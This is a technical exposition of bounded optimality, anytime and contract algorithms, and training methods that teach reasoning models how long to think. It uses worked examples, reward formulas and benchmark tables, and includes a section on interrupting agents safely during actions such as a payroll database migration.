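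These results concern the worst cases, so they do not rule out methods that are usually fast, that work for special cases, or that find a nearly optimal allocation. Conitzer and Sandholm say that they are not arguing against metareasoning. The results are also compatible with the theorem about planning, because Lin and colleagues' system only decides whether to keep running one program, whereas Conitzer and Sandholm's systems have to choose among many computations.

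### Bounded optimality

Bounded optimality removes the need for a system to find the best allocation while it runs. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one does at least as well as all the others. That program is bounded-optimal for the machine and the environments in which it will work.

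Russell and Subramanian define it as follows:

l<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>l ∈ L<sub>M</sub></sub> V(l, M, **E**)

- M is the machine, and L<sub>M</sub> is the set of all programs it can run.
- **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments.
- "Argmax" means the program l that makes this average as high as possible.

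The definition accounts for the time a program spends thinking, because the world keeps changing in the meantime. A chess program that finds perfect moves but runs out of time loses the game, and its value reflects the loss. Metareasoning is worthwhile only if it improves the program's results enough to justify the time it takes.

The table compares bounded optimality with three other standards.

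| Standard | What has to be best | Can a real machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Every action, however long it takes to find | No, except in trivial environments |
| Choosing every computation optimally | The computations and action for each decision, ignoring the time it takes to choose them | Seldom |
| Satisficing | Nothing; the system accepts the first option that is good enough | Yes, if such an option exists and the system can find it |
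| Bounded optimality | The program as a whole | Yes, by definition |

A bounded-optimal program may make a bad move in a particular game if every program that avoids the mistake does worse on average. It may also satisfice, meaning it stops at a preset level of quality, if doing so gives the best results. But a satisficing system isn't necessarily bounded-optimal, because its preset level can be a poor one.

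Russell and Subramanian demonstrated the idea with a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the address on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has 40 neural networks to choose from, and the slower ones are more accurate. Russell and Subramanian calculated the best sequence of networks in advance, so the sorter spends no time deciding which one to run. It runs them in order and uses the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. At about six letters per minute, this sequence did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware.

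Finding the exact best program is rarely possible, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are fixed numbers k and n<sub>0</sub> such that, for every other program l′ and every level of complexity n above n<sub>0</sub>:

V\*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n, **E**)

Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V\* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity n. The program can match any other program in all sufficiently complex environments if it runs on a machine that is faster by a fixed factor. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they compare sorting methods by how quickly running time grows with list length and ignore constant factors. The standard is useful only if k is reasonably small, since a program that needs a machine a billion times faster is of little practical use.

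### The designer's problem

Bounded optimality ends the regress for the running system by moving the work to its designer. Das, a computer scientist, pointed out in 2006 that this leaves two difficulties. The designer has to decide which problems to expect, with no obvious criterion for choosing them. Even with a list of expected problems, designing the best program is usually intractable. However, the designer has far more time than the running system, and every later use benefits from the design work.

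Training can do part of the design work. Russell and Subramanian considered a system that learns its procedures from practice and then arranges them in the best order. They proved that, with high probability, the system's value falls short of the best by at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>. Here ε bounds how much worse each learned procedure is than the best one with the same running time, and ε<sub>q</sub> bounds the error in its estimated quality; both shrink with more practice.

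The proof assumes that the system will later meet the same mix of problems it practiced on. Russell and Subramanian call this assumption too restrictive, because a system that learns may change which problems it meets. A language model also learns many of its stopping habits in training, but no comparable proof bounds how far those habits fall short of optimal.

### Stopping rules under new conditions

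A program that is best in one set of conditions can be the worst in another. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a system has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They show that when each second of delay carries a constant penalty, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its time penalty. With a penalty of 0.05 per second, the three procedures are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the slowest is best. With a penalty of 0.15 per second, they are worth −0.10, −0.25 and −0.35, so the fastest is best. A system trained under the higher penalty would stop after 2 seconds, and would continue to do so under the lower penalty, when the 7-second procedure would be better.

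Simple rules for the mail sorter had the same weakness. One rule picked a network with a 90 per cent chance of finishing before the next letter. It did badly when letters came every 3 seconds or faster, but it matched the best single network when they came more than 4 seconds apart. Another picked a network with a 50 per cent chance of finishing. It did well when letters came every 2 seconds or faster, but it did far worse than the best single network when they came more than 5 seconds apart.

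Russell and Subramanian also built a program that works under many different time pressures. It runs a series of programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time. In their simple model, it matches any program designed for the actual conditions if it runs on a machine four times as fast. But it cannot in general determine when to stop, so someone who knows how much delay matters has to supply either a signal that the deadline has arrived or a preset level of quality suited to the conditions.

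A language model can get some of this information from the request. A user might write that the payroll records are live and that there is no hurry, and a model trained on many such requests may learn to check its work for longer. The theory does not guarantee that it will do so in conditions its training did not cover.

A stopping rule can also give too little weight to rare dangers, even if they occurred in training. Suppose stopping before a final check saves 0.01 on most tasks but loses 5 on a few, and the model cannot tell which tasks those are. If they make up one training task in 1,000, stopping early gains about 0.005 per task on average, so training will favour it. If they make up one task in 100 after release, stopping early loses about 0.04 per task on average, and the training results would not have revealed this loss.

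## Anytime algorithms: answers that can be taken early

An anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it, and the answer improves the longer it runs, so it is useful even if it cannot tell when to stop. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the idea in 1988 in an analysis of planning under time limits. Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) surveys the use of these algorithms on problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or not worth the expense.

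A familiar example is Newton's method for square roots. To find the square root of 10, the program starts with a guess of 10 and repeatedly replaces the guess, g, with the average of g and 10/g. The next four guesses are 5.5, 3.659, 3.196 and 3.1625, and the true value is about 3.1623. Stopping after three steps gives an answer about 1 per cent too high.

Newton's method is interruptible, meaning that it has an answer ready whenever someone asks. A contract algorithm must be given its running time before it starts. It chooses its settings to fit that time, and it may have nothing usable until the time is up. A chess program set at the outset to look six moves ahead is roughly of this kind, because halfway through it may have examined only a few of its possible moves. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that interruptible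 algorithms are more convenient to use, but contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain. A contract algorithm may also be unable to use the extra time if its deadline is extended.

### Performance profiles and when to stop

A performance profile is a curve of the expected quality of an answer for each amount of computation. A developer can estimate it by running the program on many sample problems and recording the quality of its answer at each moment.

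Suppose the quality after t seconds is 1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>, where 1 is a perfect answer. Quality reaches 0.63 after 10 seconds, 0.86 after 20 and 0.95 after 30. If a perfect answer is worth 100 and each second costs c, the value of stopping at time t is:

100 × (1 − e<sup>−t/10</sup>) − ct

After t seconds, one more second adds about 10e<sup>−t/10</sup> to the value of the answer. The program should stop when this gain has fallen to c, the value lost per second of delay, which happens at t = 10 × ln(10/c). The best stopping time is about 23 seconds when c is 1, with a quality of 0.90, and about 7 seconds when c is 5, with a quality of 0.50.

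| Seconds | Quality | Value at a cost of 1 per second | Value at a cost of 5 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 43 | 15 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 63 | 3 |
| 23 | 0.90 | 67 | −25 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 58 | −102 |

A program that always runs for 23 seconds does as well as possible at the lower penalty per second, but at the higher penalty it does worse than a program that never starts. If the penalty is 10 or more per second, no amount of computation is worthwhile.

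The myopic rule, which is based only on the next step, works here because each second improves the answer by less than the one before. It would fail on a profile that stays flat for 10 seconds and then rises steeply.

### Making a contract algorithm interruptible

Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed a simple way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The system runs the algorithm for 1 unit of time, then restarts it with 2 units, then 4, doubling the time with each run. If someone interrupts, the system returns the result of the longest run it has finished. Russell and Subramanian's program for unknown deadlines, described in the previous section, uses the same series of run lengths.

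The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends, when the system has spent the time but does not yet have the result.

| Run in progress | Due to finish at | Longest finished run | Time elapsed ÷ longest finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |
| 32 | 63 | 16 | 3.94 |

The last column approaches 4 but never reaches it. Just before time 31, the system has spent nearly 16 units on a run it can't use, 8 on the run that supplies its answer, and 7 on shorter runs that the 8-unit run has replaced. A contract algorithm given the interruption time in advance could have used all 31 units on a single run. According to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020), a processor four times as fast would make up for the loss.

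Doubling is the best rate of growth. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 when b is 2 and 4.5 when b is either 1.5 or 3. The system spends too much time on short runs that it later replaces if growth is slower, and it can be interrupted far into an unfinished run if growth is faster. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no series of run lengths achieves a factor below four on a single processor.

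How much this lowers quality depends on the profile. With the profile from the stopping example and a first run of 1 second, an interruption just before 31 seconds yields the result of an 8-second run, with a quality of 0.55. A contract algorithm given the deadline in advance would have reached 0.95. An interruption just before 127 seconds yields the result of a 32-second run, with a quality of 0.96, which is only 0.04 below what the contract algorithm would have reached.

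Predicting the deadline can reduce the loss without weakening the guarantee. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), any series in which each run is twice as long as the last has a worst-case factor of four, whatever the length of the first run. The system can therefore choose the first run's length to suit the prediction. If it expects an interruption at 30 seconds, it can start with a run of 1.9 seconds instead of 1. Its 15.2-second run then finishes at 28.5 seconds, whereas the original series would have only the result of its 8-second run at the deadline.

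Additional processors also save time, but they increase the total computation. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best possible factor for m processors is (m + 1)<sup>(m+1)/m</sup>/m, which is 4 for one processor, 2.6 for two and 1.4 for ten. Ten processors together do about 14 times as much computation as the run that supplies the answer, compared with 4 times for a single processor.

These results assume that a longer run never gives a worse answer and that each run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues point out that some programs save information from one run and use it to speed up the next, so their real loss can be smaller.

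### Checking progress during a run

A performance profile is an average, and a particular run may go much better or worse. Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, therefore studied how a system can decide during a run when to stop. Before the system is used, its developer collects statistics on how answers of each quality tend to improve. During a run, the system checks the quality of its current answer and uses the statistics to estimate how much the answer would improve with more time. It also decides when to check again, since each check takes time.

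Suppose half of all problems are easy, with quality 1 − e<sup>−t/5</sup>, and half are hard, with quality 1 − e<sup>−t/40</sup>. A perfect answer is again worth 100, and each second reduces the value by 1. A system that can't check its progress does best by always stopping after 19 seconds, for an average value of 48.8. After 5 seconds, quality is 0.63 on an easy problem and 0.12 on a hard one. A system that checks at that point can stop after a total of 15 seconds on easy problems and 37 on hard ones, which raises the average to 51.7. The check is worth making if it reduces the value by less than 2.9.

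The system must be able to measure the quality of its own answer. A route planner can do this by adding up the length of its route. A model working on a mathematics problem has no such measure, because its answer is either right or wrong and the model has no way to check which. Its confidence can serve as an imperfect substitute, as in Wang and colleagues' stopping thresholds.

### Is a reasoning model an anytime algorithm?

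A reasoning model in ordinary use is not an anytime algorithm, because it writes its answer only after its reasoning trace. If it reaches a token limit before finishing the trace, the user gets no answer. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* that training methods typically count such a run as a failure. They consider this impractical for an online service, which should give a valid answer even when the thinking is incomplete. An ordinary reasoning model is not a contract algorithm either, because nobody tells it how long it has, although developers can train models to meet a stated length.

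An unfinished trace often contains material for an answer, such as a tentative result that the model was about to check. Budget forcing, introduced in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), makes the model use this material. A separate program counts the tokens in the trace. When the count reaches a maximum, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model writes the best answer it can.

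Budget forcing can also make a model think for longer. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the program replaces it with the word "Wait". The model then tends to reconsider what it has written. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes runs in which the program replaced the marker two, four or six times.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, forcing the model to think for longer raised its score from 50 to 57 per cent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain is about two more correct answers and is weak evidence by itself.

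Later work varied the method. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a version that keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token trained with reinforcement learning.

In all these versions, whoever chooses the limit does the metareasoning, and the program that enforces the limit only counts tokens or interventions. Because the program doesn't estimate what further reasoning is worth, it can cut off a model one line before the solution or prolong a trace that already contains the right answer.

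Unlike a contract algorithm, a language model can resume the same trace instead of starting again if its first answer isn't good enough, so it avoids the factor of four. Qi and colleagues suggest that a busy service could use this to stop requests once they have had enough thinking for adequate accuracy, and allow longer thinking when it has spare computing capacity.

### Measured quality at intermediate budgets

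Qi and colleagues trained a small model to answer well whenever it is interrupted. During training they let it reason for up to 8,000 tokens, then made it answer from the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens of its trace. They rewarded the reasoning by the average score of these answers. A trace that contains the right answer from token 3,500 onwards can earn 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. If the right answer appears only at token 7,000, the average is 0.25. Standard training would give both traces the same reward, because it scores only the final answer.

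The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Qi and colleagues tested it at 32 budgets, from 250 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 250. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the AIME, on an easier set of problems called MATH500, and on average across five tests, including these two.

| Training | AIME, full budget | AIME, mean over budgets | MATH500, full budget | MATH500, mean over budgets | Five tests, full budget | Five tests, mean over budgets |
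|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.3 | 16.3 | 81.1 | 74.5 | 45.6 | 39.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 19.0 | 84.7 | 77.2 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| New method, reasoning rewarded at full budget only | 32.7 | 21.9 | 85.5 | 78.2 | 52.7 | 44.9 |
| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four budgets | 32.2 | 22.9 | 85.6 | 79.4 | 52.5 | 46.0 |

Interruption does more harm on hard problems. Averaged over all budgets, the model in the last row reaches 93 per cent of its full-budget score on MATH500 but only 71 per cent on the AIME. Rewarding the reasoning at several budgets instead of one lowers the full-budget score by 0.2 points, averaged over the five tests, but raises the average over all budgets by 1.1 points.

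More of the improvement over standard training comes from other parts of the method. The version that rewards reasoning only at the full budget still beats standard training by 1.9 points across the range of budgets. That version also learns separately to write answers from unfinished traces. In a separate comparison, Qi and colleagues added only this answer-writing practice to standard training, and results at intermediate budgets improved significantly.

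How well a model writes an answer from a trace also determines whether more thinking can make the answer worse. A short trace is the beginning of the longer one, so a perfect answer-writer given the longer trace could ignore the extra part and do no worse. Qi and colleagues use this reasoning to show that expected accuracy never falls as the budget grows. But a real model can't reliably identify which part to ignore, so it may find the right answer, then reject it and report a wrong one.

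Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, found exceptions to the rule. They cut off the reasoning traces of seven models at 100 to 800 tokens for trip planning and at 200 to 1,600 tokens for the AIME and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science). They then asked each model to answer from what remained. The trip-planning score is the percentage of the traveller's requirements that the plan meets. The table shows four of the models.

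| Model | Trips, largest budget | Trips, mean over budgets | AIME, largest budget | AIME, mean over budgets | GPQA, largest budget | GPQA, mean over budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 74.7 | 66.8 | 24.0 | 11.1 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 36.7 | 37.9 | 32.0 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 50.9 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.5 | 73.6 | 17.1 | 23.6 | 39.3 | 46.4 |

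In 11 of the 21 combinations of model and test, the score at the largest budget is below the mean, so quality must have fallen at some point as the budget grew. One possible reason is that a model with only a short piece of trace does much of its reasoning in the answer, where it does not count against the budget. Qi and colleagues guarded against this by limiting each answer to 128 tokens. The individual scores should be read with some caution, because they include a puzzling 99.3 per cent on GPQA for Grok-3-mini, nearly 30 points above the larger Grok-3.

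Zhang and colleagues summarise each profile with an Anytime Index, the area under the curve of quality against tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At each budget the index uses the best score up to that point, so a model that scores 60, then 40, then 30 counts as scoring 60 throughout. A service could only achieve that by knowing where quality peaks and keeping the answer from the peak. The plain mean of the scores is a better guide for anyone who interrupts the model and takes its latest answer.

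Zhang and colleagues also changed the profiles without retraining the models, by adding examples of good and bad reasoning, cut to the same length, to each model's instructions. GPT-oss-120B's mean score on trip planning rose from 37.9 to 76.7. Its GPQA score at the largest budget rose from 44.3 to 69.4, which is now above its mean GPQA score of 66.2. Its mean score on the AIME fell slightly. A performance profile therefore applies only to a particular model, set of instructions and kind of problem, and a developer who changes the instructions has to measure it again.

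A score of 50 per cent also means different things on these tests. On the AIME, it means that half the answers are wrong, so an early answer to a single problem may be useless. In trip planning, it can mean that every plan meets half the requirements. A traveller can revise such a plan, but can't book it if one of the flights doesn't exist.

### When the system acts as well as thinks

Interrupting a mathematical proof harmlessly leaves it unfinished, but interrupting a database migration, in which a system moves records from one structure to another, can leave the database unusable. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 employee records to a new payroll table and deletes each old record once it has copied it. If someone stops it after 6,000, neither table is complete. A payroll program will then fail to pay 4,000 people if it reads the new table, or the other 6,000 if it reads the old one.

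If asked for its progress, the agent might still give a good early answer by reporting that it has moved 6,000 records and listing the rest. But having an early answer doesn't guarantee that a system will be in a safe state after an interruption, or vice versa.

| | Safe to interrupt | Unsafe to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Has a useful answer early | A planner improving a draft route | An agent that can report a likely fault while it is halfway through moving records |
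| Has no useful answer early | A search for a proof | An agent that moves records and reports only at the end |

A performance profile describes only the quality of the answer. When an agent acts, the value of stopping should also include a deduction for the state it leaves behind. In the migration, this deduction is zero before the first deletion, large in the middle, and zero again at the end. The best time to stop is therefore before the agent starts deleting or after it finishes, even if the quality of its answer rises smoothly throughout.

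The methods for making thought interruptible do not carry over to actions. The doubling schedule loses only time when it abandons an unfinished run, but an agent can't abandon half a migration and start a longer one from the same point. Budget forcing can cut off a maths trace anywhere, whereas the same limit applied to an agent may stop it between the tool call that deletes the old records and the one that writes the new ones.

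Engineers have long had ways to make such work safe to interrupt. The agent can build the new table as a copy and switch the payroll program over in a single step at the end. Until then, anyone can stop the agent and the old table will still work. Databases also offer transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. These methods work for records inside one database but can't recall an email or a bank transfer, so an agent should prepare such actions in full and carry them out last.

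When a copy is impossible, finishing the work may be the quickest way to reach a safe state. Suppose the migration takes 60 seconds, and undoing it takes as long as the work done so far. If a stop order arrives after 20 seconds, undoing the work takes 20 seconds and finishing it takes 40. After 50 seconds, undoing takes 50 and finishing takes 10. But if the person gave the order because the agent was moving the wrong records, finishing would make matters worse. The person therefore has to specify whether the agent should freeze, undo its work or finish the current step.

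There may also be a delay before a stop takes effect. Zhang's *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* points out that when a program cancels a job, the machine running it may continue to use resources for a while. Similarly, an agent's controller could show that a task has ended while a command sent earlier is still deleting records from a database. Whoever stops the agent needs confirmation from the database as well as from the agent.

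Zhang also argues that a system should consider how much work recovery would take when it decides whether to start a job. The paper is about reasoning that begins before a user has finished speaking and that the system may have to discard, but the argument applies at least as strongly to actions. An agent that knows its limit in advance can therefore also use it to decide whether to start an action. If it has 5,000 tokens left and a migration takes 8,000, it can leave the records alone. If the migration takes 4,000 tokens and undoing it could take 3,000, the agent should still wait, since a failure near the end would leave it without enough tokens to restore the old table.

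## How reasoning models learn to ration their thinking

A reasoning model has to decide when to stop thinking, and it learns this mainly from the rewards in its training. Alex Graves showed in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) that a neural network can learn how many steps to take on each input if its training penalizes every extra step. In a reasoning model the steps are tokens of text, and the most common reward doesn't penalize extra tokens.

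### When only correct answers earn a reward

DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, learned mathematics and programming from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that the content of the reasoning trace did not affect the reward. Training of this kind often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

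1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, r.
3. The training procedure calculates each attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation, using the rewards of all the attempts at that question.
4. It adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage become less likely. It also limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

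Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, even if it contributed nothing to the answer. If all eight attempts are correct, every advantage is zero, so training doesn't favor a 500-token attempt over a 5,000-token one.

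The original version of GRPO even favours length among incorrect attempts. It divides each attempt's effect on the model by its number of tokens, so an incorrect attempt of 10,000 tokens is discouraged a tenth as much per token as one of 1,000. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, cite 2025 work identifying this as a cause of runaway growth in length. They give every token equal weight instead.

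An obvious remedy is to reduce the reward slightly for each token, but dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate the reduction. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, four earn 1.00, and four slightly longer ones earn 0.99. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had been right and four wrong. The model would learn as much from saving a few tokens as from solving a problem. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

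### A reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation:

R = log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × l(z)

- x is the question, y is the correct answer and z is the reasoning trace.
- p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing the trace, and p(y | x) is the probability without it.
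- l(z) is the number of tokens in the trace, and γ is the penalty per token, which they set at 0.1.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering correctly without reasoning. A trace of 20 tokens raises the chance to 60 per cent. With natural logarithms, the benefit is log(0.60 ÷ 0.05) = 2.48 and the penalty is 2, so the reward is 0.48. A trace of 60 tokens raises the chance to 95 per cent, for a benefit of 2.94 and a penalty of 6, so the reward is −3.06. The shorter trace earns the higher reward even though it leaves a 40 per cent chance of error. If the model already had a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly, the benefit of any trace would be at most 0.11, enough to offset the penalty for about one token.

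This reward uses the correct answer, unlike the value of computation in the theory, so a developer can calculate it only in training, after the model has finished reasoning. A deployed model has to rely on what it learned in training about which questions benefit from reasoning.

De Sabbata and colleagues had their model write four traces per question, then trained it further on the traces with above-average rewards, rather than using GRPO. They repeated this five times with questions on school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. For comparison, they trained models with STaR, an earlier method that keeps traces leading to correct answers, whatever their length. The table gives scores on a rescaled measure of accuracy.

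| Method | Llama 3B, accuracy | Llama 3B, tokens | Llama 8B, accuracy | Llama 8B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5 | 0 | 45.8 | 0 |
| Reasoning prompted by examples | 34.8 | 262 | 56.4 | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4 | 223 | 61.9 | 215 |
| Value-of-computation reward | 50.1 | 171 | 63.5 | 146 |

Compared with STaR, the new reward cut token use by 23 per cent on the smaller model and 32 per cent on the larger. The accuracy gains were within the margin of error.

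De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to ration their reasoning or merely to write less. They separated the questions that a model could answer immediately from those it couldn't. Traces on the easier questions were up to 50 per cent shorter. But immediate answers did badly mainly on arithmetic and logic, so the models may partly have learned which subjects need reasoning rather than which individual questions do.

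### Training to a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, had the user choose the length. Each training request included a target number of tokens, and the reward fell as the model moved away from it in either direction:

r = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |target − tokens used|

With their α of 0.0003 and a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 if the model meets the target and 0.7 if it uses 2,000 tokens. A correct answer after 5,000 tokens scores −0.2, less than a wrong answer of the right length. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was more accurate than budget forcing at the same lengths. One advantage of this training over budget forcing is that the model can plan for its limit.

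The user still has to choose a sensible target, and *E1* points out that this requires knowing beforehand how hard the problem is. A user who asks for 1,000 tokens on the payroll fault may get a hurried guess, while one who asks for 10,000 on the capital of Australia gets padding. *E1* therefore trains a model to follow a relative effort setting. At maximum effort, the number of tokens adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

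Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a model that writes a shorter trace may have stopped sooner without reasoning more efficiently. Suppose a model normally writes 2,000 tokens and a low-effort setting reduces this to 800. If its answers are no better than they would be if its normal trace were cut off at 800 tokens, the setting has only changed when it stops. Carlon and colleagues therefore compare paired runs of the same question at equal lengths.

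### Choosing a mode before reasoning

Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model to choose its own effort by starting each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. NoThink allows a little reasoning but encourages a quick answer. If the answer is correct and L is the number of tokens after the first word, the rewards are:

- NoThink: 1.3 × 0.99984<sup>L</sup>, with a limit of 1,024 tokens
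- Short: 1.2 × 0.99994<sup>L</sup>, with a limit of 3,000 tokens
- Long: 1, with no separate limit

A wrong answer, or one beyond the mode's limit, earns 0. A response that doesn't start with a mode earns −0.5. The formulas give these rewards for correct answers:

| Tokens | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
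| 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The model has to choose between Long and NoThink before attempting the problem, so training favours the one with the higher average reward. Suppose Long solves one kind of problem 96 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.96. If NoThink takes 500 tokens and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, its average is 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08, so training favours NoThink even though accuracy falls by 6 percentage points. If NoThink succeeds only half the time, its average is 0.60 and training favours Long. The average rewards are equal when NoThink succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

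A model trained this way tends to settle on a single mode. A mode that does slightly better appears more often, receives more reinforcement, and soon displaces the others. Kassenaar and colleagues prevented this by requiring some attempts in every mode for the first 45 of 90 training steps. They also raised the advantage of correct attempts in underused modes and lowered that of incorrect attempts in overused ones. When they removed the bonuses for brevity for the last 30 steps, so that all three modes earned the same reward, the model kept using all of them, although the token limits still applied.

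Kassenaar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. On MATH500, its average response fell 41 per cent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. It used 76 per cent fewer tokens on a set of grade-school problems and 12 per cent fewer on the much harder AIME. The model mostly chose NoThink mode for the easiest MATH500 problems and Long mode for the hardest. Models trained to use only one mode would have needed 27 per cent more tokens to reach the same accuracy, so the saving came partly from adapting the mode to each problem.

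Kassenaar and colleagues tried an earlier version of the approach, with two modes and no separate limits, on a number puzzle called Countdown, but it failed. The model settled on one mode within 50 steps. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and more reasoning did not help with the puzzles the model couldn't solve, so it had nothing to gain from choosing between modes.

### Deciding whether to think and how much

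*When2Think* combines the choice of mode with control over the length of the trace. Before training, a reference model attempts each problem several times. Its success rate indicates how easy the problem is, and its average number of tokens indicates how much reasoning the problem usually takes. The reward is:

r = V × (1 + λδ) − a

- V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.
- a is 0.9 times the reference model's success rate.
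- δ is the largest possible bonus for efficiency.
- λ is the share of that bonus the attempt earns. It is 1 if the model answers directly and e<sup>−aT/τ</sup> if it reasons, where T is the number of tokens it uses and τ is the reference model's average.

Suppose the reference model always solves an easy problem and uses 2,000 tokens on average. A correct trace earns 64 per cent of the bonus if it is 1,000 tokens long and 41 per cent if it is 2,000. On a hard problem, the reference model succeeds one time in ten and uses 10,000 tokens. A correct trace of that length earns 91 per cent of the bonus, and a correct trace of 20,000 tokens still earns 84 per cent. The model being trained therefore has a much stronger incentive to be brief on easy problems than on hard ones. It gets no bonus for a wrong answer, however short.

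Subtracting *a* would have no effect in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same problem, because *a* is the same for all of them. *When2Think* compares rewards across different problems, so a correct answer to a hard problem counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one.

The table compares the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original and with DeepScaleR, which was trained with standard reinforcement learning on the same problems. GSM-Plus consists of altered grade-school problems. Accuracy is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in three attempts.

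| Model | GSM-Plus | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 | 590 | 46.0 | 14,195 | 32.0 | 12,616 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.4 | 1,358 | 58.0 | 8,473 | 39.3 | 8,074 |
| *When2Think* | 85.7 | 1,052 | 56.0 | 10,236 | 40.0 | 9,549 |

The new model scored 10 points higher than the original on AIME 2024 and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR did about as well with even fewer tokens, so the AIME results do not show that the new reward saves more tokens than standard training. The new model chose to reason on every AIME problem, so its saving there came entirely from shorter traces. The evidence for better rationing is stronger on easier problems. On GSM-Plus, the new model matched DeepScaleR's accuracy with 23 per cent fewer tokens. On MATH500, it reasoned on about 20 per cent of the easiest problems and over 70 per cent of the hardest.

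A larger, 7-billion-parameter version used fewer tokens than its original on MATH500 but more on the AIME, so a reward for efficiency doesn't always make a model write less.

None of these rewards depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An error in a school exercise and a payroll repair that deletes old records would both be marked incorrect and earn the same reward. A model can learn from such rewards to think longer about hard questions, but nothing in them trains it to think longer about dangerous ones. If deleting the records looks easy, the training favours a quick decision.

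### Routers and stopping rules

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a separate program control how much it computes. Snell and colleagues reported in 2024 that matching the method and amount of computation to each question's difficulty could be more than four times as efficient as drawing many samples for every question and picking the best.

A router reads a request and chooses a model or a mode. Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of computation per request and a large one uses 10, and 70 per cent of requests are easy enough for the small model. A perfect router would use an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units, compared with 10 if the large model handled everything. If the router sends a tenth of the hard requests to the small model, the average falls to 3.43. A developer who tracks only computing costs would see this as an improvement, even though 3 per cent of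 all requests get a less capable model than they need.

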